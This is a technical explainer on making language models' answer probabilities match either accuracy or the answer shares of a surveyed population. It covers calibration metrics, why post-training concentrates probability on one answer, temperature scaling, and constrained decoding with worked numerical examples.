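# Calibrating a language model's confidence and matching its answers to a target population

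## What it means for a model's probabilities to match the truth or a population

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Calibration means making such probabilities agree with something outside the model. In the older sense of the word, probabilities should match how often predictions turn out to be correct. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. The word is now also used when researchers put survey questions to language models, often to try out a questionnaire or simulate a public. In that case, the probability of each answer should match the share of the population that gives it.

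Models trained as assistants commonly match neither the truth nor a population, because they put far too much probability on a single answer. Engineers can adjust a finished model's outputs without changing its weights, the numbers fixed in training. These post-hoc methods have a good record of bringing confidence into line with accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they can also make a model answer as a given population does, and that depends on what exactly the probabilities should match.

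### How an answer gets its probability

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating a model's scores, called logits, makes them all positive, and dividing each result by the total makes them sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged.

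Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, which is about −0.8 for "all". Within one step, log-probabilities differ from logits by the same constant for every token, so softmax gives the same probabilities from either. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, and the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

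Multiple choice makes this easier because the prompt can list the options by letter, so the answer is a single token. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from a standing panel of US adults. They converted each letter's log-probability to a probability and divided it by the total for all the letters, ignoring every other token. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that would begin a sentence instead. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 gives 0.025, 0.125, 0.75 and 0.10, which is the model's response distribution for the question. Where a survey offered refusal as an option, Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the total and compared refusal rates separately.

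One can also get a distribution from a model by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking it to write out percentages. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating these methods as interchangeable with letter probabilities.

### Right as often as confident, or divided as people divide

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of what can be called accuracy calibration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Confidence here is the probability on the model's top answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin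 $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might make 50 predictions with confidence 0.9 and get 40 right, then make another 50 with confidence 0.6 and get 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of predictions, is 0.05.

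All of this requires each question to have a correct answer. Distributional calibration instead means matching the answers of a group of people. If 35% of them choose an answer, the model should give that answer a probability of 0.35.

Matching the truth and matching a population can require different probabilities, in which case no tuning will make one model do both. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of yes on each of a hundred yes-no questions, and an evaluator follows common practice and marks the majority answer as correct. A model that puts 0.60 on yes matches the people exactly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40, which is very high, because it is right every time with a confidence of only 0.60. A model that puts 1.00 on yes has an ECE of zero but gives no probability to the answer that 40% of people chose.

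*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses this conflict to argue against the usual metric, expected calibration error (ECE). It holds that any classifier whose output equals the distribution of human judgements should count as perfectly calibrated. Such a classifier always ranks the majority's answer first, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence is the majority's share, which is below 1 whenever anybody dissents. Its ECE is therefore one minus the average majority share, and lowering the ECE requires moving the probabilities away from the distribution of human judgements.

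Baan and colleagues checked this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items picked because earlier annotators had disagreed. The votes on some items split almost evenly. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people said "The woman is sewing" is definitely correct, 34 said it is definitely incorrect, and 31 chose neither. The oracle, which copies the human votes perfectly, had an ECE of 0.25 on the part of the data they tested. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had an ECE of 0.14, so it ranked above the oracle. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities using a single number, then cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. They had picked the temperature with the lowest ECE, so these figures don't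 show how close a temperature chosen to match the human votes would have come.

The premise carries most of the weight in this argument. Someone who only wants to know how often a model's top answer will be the majority's can reject it, and for that person ECE against the majority is a perfectly sensible number. For anyone trying to reproduce a population, though, the premise is just the goal restated, and the conclusion follows. (The 0.25 is larger than ordinary data would give, because the items were borderline by design.)

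ECE's problem here comes mostly from treating the majority's answer as correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, separate calibration to the majority's label from calibration to a label drawn at random from the people who answered. Under random draws, the model with 0.60 on yes is calibrated, since 60% of the people drawn agree with it. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, reaches the same conclusion from theory: for a model that has the true probabilities, ECE against thresholded labels never reaches zero, while ECE against sampled outcomes goes to zero as the data grow. Leznik also writes that ECE gives a better score to an overconfident model even against sampled outcomes, but that does not follow, because ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the confidence.

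Calibration against the answers of randomly drawn people is still too weak a test of whether a model matches a population. Suppose 80% of people answer yes on half the questions and 40% on the other half, and the model gives yes a probability of 0.60 on every question. Across all the questions, a randomly drawn person answers yes 60% of the time, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the model is off by 20 percentage points on every question. Baan and colleagues ask for agreement on each question, which requires a measure of distance between two distributions.

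### Measuring the gap on one question

The arithmetic uses an invented survey item, question A, with four ordered options from "a great deal" to "not at all".

| Option | Human share | Model probability | Log-probability | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A great deal | 0.10 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.09 |
| 2. A fair amount | 0.35 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.31 |
| 3. Not much | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
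| 4. Not at all | 0.15 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.10 |

The model's favourite is also the people's favourite, so an accuracy test would give it full marks.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.50. This means half of the model's probability is on the wrong option and would have to move for the two distributions to match. Giving every option 0.25, without reading the question, gets a distance of 0.25, and putting everything on option 3 gets 0.60. So although the model ranks the most popular answer first on question A, it does worse than blind guessing.

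Real surveys show the same pattern. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, score models by total variation distance averaged over questions and groups of people. On their data, the uniform guess scored 0.36. A predictor that put all its probability on each group's actual most popular answer scored 0.71, about twice as bad. They chose many of the questions because groups disagreed on them, so the exact figures will not carry over to other surveys.

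Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model with all its probability on "a fair amount" and a model with all of it on "not at all" would both score 1. So Santurkar and colleagues preferred the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. On question A, the distance is 0.59 steps out of a possible 3.

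The Brier score adds up squared differences instead. For question A,

$$0.09^2 + 0.31^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.364$$

Squaring makes the one large error on option 3 account for about two thirds of the total.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios. With $p$ for the human shares and $q$ for the model's probabilities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.230 + 0.759 - 0.324 + 0.165 = 0.83$$

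Most of this divergence comes from option 2, where the model has 0.04 and the people 0.35. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.57, so the direction needs to be stated. KL in the direction above grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people gave approaches zero. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers split 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3, 0.0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave, so the KL divergence is infinite. Some authors use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite. For question A, it is 0.15.

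The choice among these measures also matters when the only data are individual answers. Tao and colleagues point out that the Brier score and log loss (the negative log-probability of the answer someone gave) are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true distribution minimises their average. Log loss averaged over the people who answered equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on those people, so minimising one minimises the other. Total variation distance lacks this property when it is computed against one person's answer at a time. On the 60–40 question, the correct prediction of 0.60 has an average distance of 0.48 from a single answer, while a prediction of 1.00 has a lower average distance of 0.40. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with an average of 0.48 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Log loss and the Brier score are therefore better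 for fitting a correction to individual answers, though total variation distance is still suitable for reporting how closely the result matches the population shares.

### Which people, and asked what

All these measures take the human shares as given. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to produce each response as that population is. They distinguish this from showing a reader the whole range of reasonable answers and from following one specified perspective on request. They argue that it is useful for tasks such as piloting surveys and simulating populations. They also acknowledge that such a model would express harmful opinions as often as the population does, that many open-ended questions have no recorded response frequencies, and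 that nobody has settled which population a general-purpose assistant should match.

Naming a country only partly specifies the target population. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the statistical methods, recommends fixing the target population and the exact quantity to be estimated before choosing how to generate answers. Wu and Bodhwani's list of details to settle includes the sampling frame (the list or procedure from which the survey drew its respondents), the date, the question wording and the weights.

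Wording alone can greatly change the answers a model is meant to match. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 poll in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule and 25% opposed it. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% against. Counting everyone else as a third answer, the total variation distance between the two results is 0.25, the same as between a blind guess and the people's answers in question A. Earlier questions can also affect answers. In December 2008, 88% of respondents who had just rated George W. Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. A model can therefore only match the answers to a particular question, asked in a particular way at a particular time.

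Raw survey results can also misrepresent a population because surveys reach some people more easily than others. Weights correct for this by counting some respondents more than others. Suppose over-50s make up 60% of a sample but half of the population, and 80% of them answer yes, against 30% of younger people. The raw share of yes is 60%, but the weighted share is 55%, so a model that matched the raw figure exactly would be five points too high. Real weighting has more stages. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) uses a national media survey whose statisticians start from each person's chance of selection, adjust for household members who did not respond, then rescale until the weighted sample agrees with official totals by region, sex and age.

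A model can match a population overall without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps these rates gets the overall rate of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

The human shares are also estimates. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a share of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.015, not counting errors from memory or question wording. A model within a percentage point or two of the published figure may therefore be as close as can be determined from the survey.

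## Why assistants put too much probability on one answer

Assistants' answer probabilities often differ from the human shares by far more than sampling error can explain, because assistants put too much probability on one answer. Much of that concentration develops after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which raters picked the better of two responses, and many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

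### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots the probability GPT-4 gave each lettered option against how often that option was correct, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

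That result came from one model, now long superseded, that answered with single letters. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds when models answer in their own words. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form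 of preference training that learns directly from pairs of responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the log loss that pretraining minimises. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss, and successful training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining leaves no such improvements, which is plausible and fits their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning don't, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

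The argument also fails when a model reasons step by step. To adjust its confidence, the model must predict how its answers will divide before it starts writing, and it can't do this on a hard mathematics problem. Pretrained models did lose their calibration when they reasoned through mathematics problems, but they became *under*confident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set.

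In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by giving 22,267 factual questions to five pretrained models and their post-trained counterparts.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
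| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The ECE rises in every row, but the size of the rise needs some discounting. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, and each lost point adds about 0.01 to an overconfident model's ECE, so lower accuracy accounts for perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the rise. Confidence here is also the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which many predictable words in a long answer can raise.

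Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat template, the markup that presents a prompt as a turn in a conversation. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models bare text instead, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B, so their counts don't really support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that conversational roles also affect confidence, with post-trained models more confident in an answer presented as their own earlier output than in the same answer coming from the user.

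These questions all have correct answers, but models can concentrate probability just as heavily when no answer is better than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on some prompts where every option should be equally likely, the models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the gap between logits exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

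### How a reward sharpens the distribution

Preference training commonly rewards the responses that raters would prefer and charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability for response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The aim is to maximise

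$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its price. Since the probabilities must sum to one, we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

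Solving for $\ln\pi(y)$ gives $\ln p_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This result is standard. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in the same way, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Because $\beta$ divides the reward inside an exponential, a weak penalty (small $\beta$) turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. For example, if the only two possible responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$, the better one becomes $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 0.88.

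Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a claim about raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a response may win partly for being typical, whatever its quality. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the reference model's own log-probability and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the previous result gives

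$$\pi(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the exponent is 4. Then $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ and $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16.

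### How good the case for typicality is

Zhang and colleagues tested the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, the more typical response got the higher helpfulness score more often than chance. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which pretrained model measured typicality, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised its chance of getting the higher score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

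So the bias probably exists, though equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and clearer or more complete ones might be both more probable and more helpful. In a second test, across four preference datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred response the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the test didn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

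The estimates are also weak evidence of how large the exponent is. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability *per token*, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Their fit therefore implies an exponent of $1 + \alpha/(N\beta)$ for a response of $N$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token response. HelpSteer's raters judged written responses, so applying the 6.7 figure to single-letter survey answers is a long extrapolation.

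Overconfidence also appears where raters' preference for familiar prose could not have caused it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares several ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. For classification tasks, its DPO pairs set the correct label against a randomly chosen wrong one. DPO still damaged calibration, while supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident.

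Several explanations do not rely on typicality. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the ideal distribution is itself concentrated when the KL penalty is weak or all correct answers earn equal rewards. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's ratios among correct answers, so an equally good answer that was rare before training stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only holds it back. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network unable to represent the ideal distribution may settle on a few safe outputs when $\beta$ is small.

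Huang and colleagues point to DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected response grows, so training always favors a wider gap. This is true when each pair has one fixed verdict. If 60% of raters preferred one response and 40% the other, and the training data recorded both verdicts, a finite gap would minimize the loss. Benchmarks may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* notes that most of them score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

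In Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints released from every training stage, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than the DPO that followed it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the ordinary assistant, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model kept 93%. Switching off the written reasoning didn't restore the variety.

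Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the typicality formula can't account for these losses directly. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the data, since the reasoning version had learned from the outputs of just two other models. (Those models had also been through post-training, so their text could have passed on a bias from it.) This is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, because a model that accurately reproduces a narrow set of examples will have narrow outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that outputs can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. Work by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traces the loss to DPO instead.

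Typicality is probably one cause, but nobody has established how large its effect is. The general formula, in which the reward is divided by $\beta$, is better established, though it describes the optimum of training, which a real model may not reach.

### What a temperature could undo

Dividing logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show. A temperature of $1+\alpha/\beta$ therefore cancels the typicality exponent exactly. In the example, $T = 4$ turns 0.84 and 0.16 back into 0.6 and 0.4. (The formula concerns whole responses, so this works for answers of one token; applying a temperature at each step of a longer answer has a different effect.)

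The rest of the reward doesn't cancel. After the correction, the probabilities are proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If the less common answer in the example also earns 0.2 more true reward, perhaps because raters find it more tactful, training produces probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59, and a temperature of 4 turns these into 0.48 and 0.52. No temperature can restore 0.6 and 0.4, because changing the temperature never changes which answer is more probable. Rewards of this kind vary between answers and between questions, so no single temperature can correct for them. This may partly explain why a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*.

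Even a perfect reversal only recovers the reference model. If that model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, the reversal does not restore any variety lost in that step. If it is the pretrained model, its probabilities describe how text like the prompt tends to continue. In the training text, a question about trust in government might precede a news report of the majority view, a forum argument, or a questionnaire someone filled in decades ago in another country. This text also overrepresents people who write a lot, and it is not weighted to match a census.

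Undoing the sharpening can therefore move a model away from its target. If 90% of the chosen population give the first answer in the example, restoring the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the total variation distance from 0.06 to 0.30. The same correction reduces the distance from 0.54 to 0.30 if only 30% give that answer.

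## Constrained decoding: restricting the output to permitted answers

Flattening or sharpening a model's answer probabilities requires a list of answers, but an assistant often puts much of its probability on replies outside it. When asked how much it trusts the government, it may decline or begin a paragraph of caveats. Constrained decoding rules out such replies during generation. Software developers mostly use it to get output that another program can read, such as a database query or JSON (a common data format). Survey researchers use it to restrict the reply to one of the questionnaire's options.

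### Masking and renormalising

The user first defines the permitted outputs, either as a list or as a grammar (a set of rules that generates every permitted string). At each step, a token is allowed if at least one permitted output begins with the text so far followed by that token. The software masks every other token by adding −∞ to its logit, then applies softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the masked tokens get zero probability, and the probabilities of the allowed tokens increase proportionally so that they sum to one. The model draws a token, the software appends it to the text, and the procedure repeats. The token that ends a reply is allowed only when the text is a complete permitted output. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every reply that finishes under these rules is permitted.

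If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the masked probability of an allowed token is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)}$$

This is the definition of a conditional probability, so for a one-token answer, such as an option letter, masking gives exactly the model's distribution conditional on a permitted answer. Santurkar and colleagues computed their letter probabilities the same way.

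### What the mask discards

Suppose a different model answers question A, the invented item from earlier, and puts 0.70 on declining.

| Reply | Human share | Model, unrestricted | Model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A great deal | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2. A fair amount | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 3. Not much | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 4. Not at all | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

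The total variation distance from the human shares is 0.70 without the mask and 0.20 with it. Some of that improvement is real, because nobody in the survey declined. But the masked column would look the same whether the model never declined or declined 99.9% of the time, as long as the ratios between the options were the same. Anyone reporting masked answers should therefore also give the total probability on the permitted answers before masking, which is 0.30 here. Where the survey recorded refusals, the user can instead keep "refused" as a permitted answer and compare its probability with the share of people who refused.

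Models often avoid the given options when nothing forces them to choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without telling them to pick one. Four models, including three GPT models, never gave a valid answer. Adding an instruction to choose changed the models' responses substantially.

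Even when a model answers the question, it may not start with the option letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable first token was a valid option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this happened 9.5% of the time. When they compared only the option letters, the most probable one was correct for 63.1% of questions, so small probabilities far down the list can still carry a lot of information. This varies by model. For Gemma-2-9B, the most probable letter was correct for only 33.9% of questions.

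Their remedy was to begin the model's reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Llama's most probable next token was then a valid letter 99.3% of the time, and its accuracy on the letters rose to 68.4%. Gemma's accuracy rose to 72.1%. Phi-4-14B still produced valid letters only 41.2% of the time, up from 10.7%. Accuracy calibration also improved, with Llama's error on MMLU, measured by a variant of ECE, falling from 0.206 to 0.129. These results are for questions with correct answers. For surveys, the method poses a problem because the opening words changed the probabilities of the letters, so a model has no single distribution over the options until the text before the answer is fixed.

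Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared a model's most probable letter with the answer it went on to write. They asked six models 414 opinion questions, ten times each with the options shuffled, and trained a classifier to identify the choice in each written reply. The letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, since the small model refused about half the questions, but a considerable mismatch remained without them. An example in the prompt could also skew the first token. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the large model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

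These were 2023 models, and the mismatch shrank with size, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The mismatch also compares only top choices, not full distributions, and a model's written answer may itself be far from the public's. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared newer models with human respondents and found that methods based on first-token probabilities gave more invalid answers than other methods and often matched people less well.

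### Why masking distorts longer answers

With several tokens, masking no longer gives the conditional distribution. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show this with an example adapted from Park and colleagues, who in 2024 gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of sampling from the correct distribution. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The permitted outputs are 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17. Conditional on a permitted output, each should have probability

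$$\frac{1/32}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$$

Masking works one digit at a time. Both 0 and 1 can begin a permitted string, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and each digit keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, only another 0 is allowed, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1 at each of the four remaining steps. As a result, 00000 has probability 1/2, and the other 16 permitted strings have probability 1/32 each. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.44.

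The unrestricted model would have followed an initial 0 with four more 0s only one time in sixteen. Masking forces that continuation every time, without lowering the probability of the first 0 to account for how unlikely a valid ending was.

The same thing can happen with survey options written out in words. In question A, two options begin with "A" and two with "Not". Suppose the model starts its reply with "A" with probability 0.30 and with "Not" with probability 0.10. "A" also begins sentences like "A lot depends on which government", so only 10% of the replies that start with it are one of the options, compared with 80% of those that start with "Not". Masking doesn't account for this, so it gives the two favourable options, which begin with "A", a share of 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The correct figure is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.08), or 27%. The options' first words have therefore made a public that mostly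 distrusts the government appear to trust it.

### The exact correction

The remedy is to weight each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. Let $h(v)$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely after token $v$, produces a permitted output. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of $v$ at this step is

$$p(v \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v)\,h(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)\,h(w)}$$

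In the five-digit example, $h$ is 1/16 for an initial 0 and 1 for an initial 1. The weights are $1/2 \times 1/16 = 1/32$ and $1/2 \times 1 = 16/32$, which give probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. The digits after an initial 1 are unrestricted, so the 16 strings that start with 1 are equally likely and each has probability 1/17, as required.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is correct at a given step only when $h$ is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that if the largest $h$ is $r$ times the smallest, the error at that step, measured as total variation distance, is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r}$. This bound is too loose to be much help. In the trust example, $r$ is 8 and the bound is 1.02, but total variation distance can never exceed 1.

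Strictly speaking, the condition applies to option letters as well. Masking the first token conditions on the reply starting with a letter, which is slightly different from conditioning on the whole reply being a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that an "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C". If the model would stop after "C" every time but after "A" only half the time, the exact correction halves the weight of A relative to C.

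For a closed survey question, the exact distribution over the permitted answers takes little compute to find. One computes the probability of each complete option, including the token that ends the reply, and divides it by the total for all options. A survey question with five options should never need a more elaborate method. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on lists of 3 to 24 permitted JSON strings. Masking was off by a total variation distance of 0.17 to 0.68, and enumerating the options eliminated the error.

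Longer formats can have many more permitted outputs. If the model has to divide 100% among five options in whole-number percentages, there are about 4.6 million. Nie and colleagues prove that computing $h$ exactly is #P-hard for grammars in general, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

### Approximating it

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs. The remaining outputs follow the correct distribution exactly. The number of attempts depends on how often the model complies. The model that declined 70% of the time would need 3.3 attempts per answer on average, which is tolerable. But in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of the 500 test scripts that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for a database program were valid.

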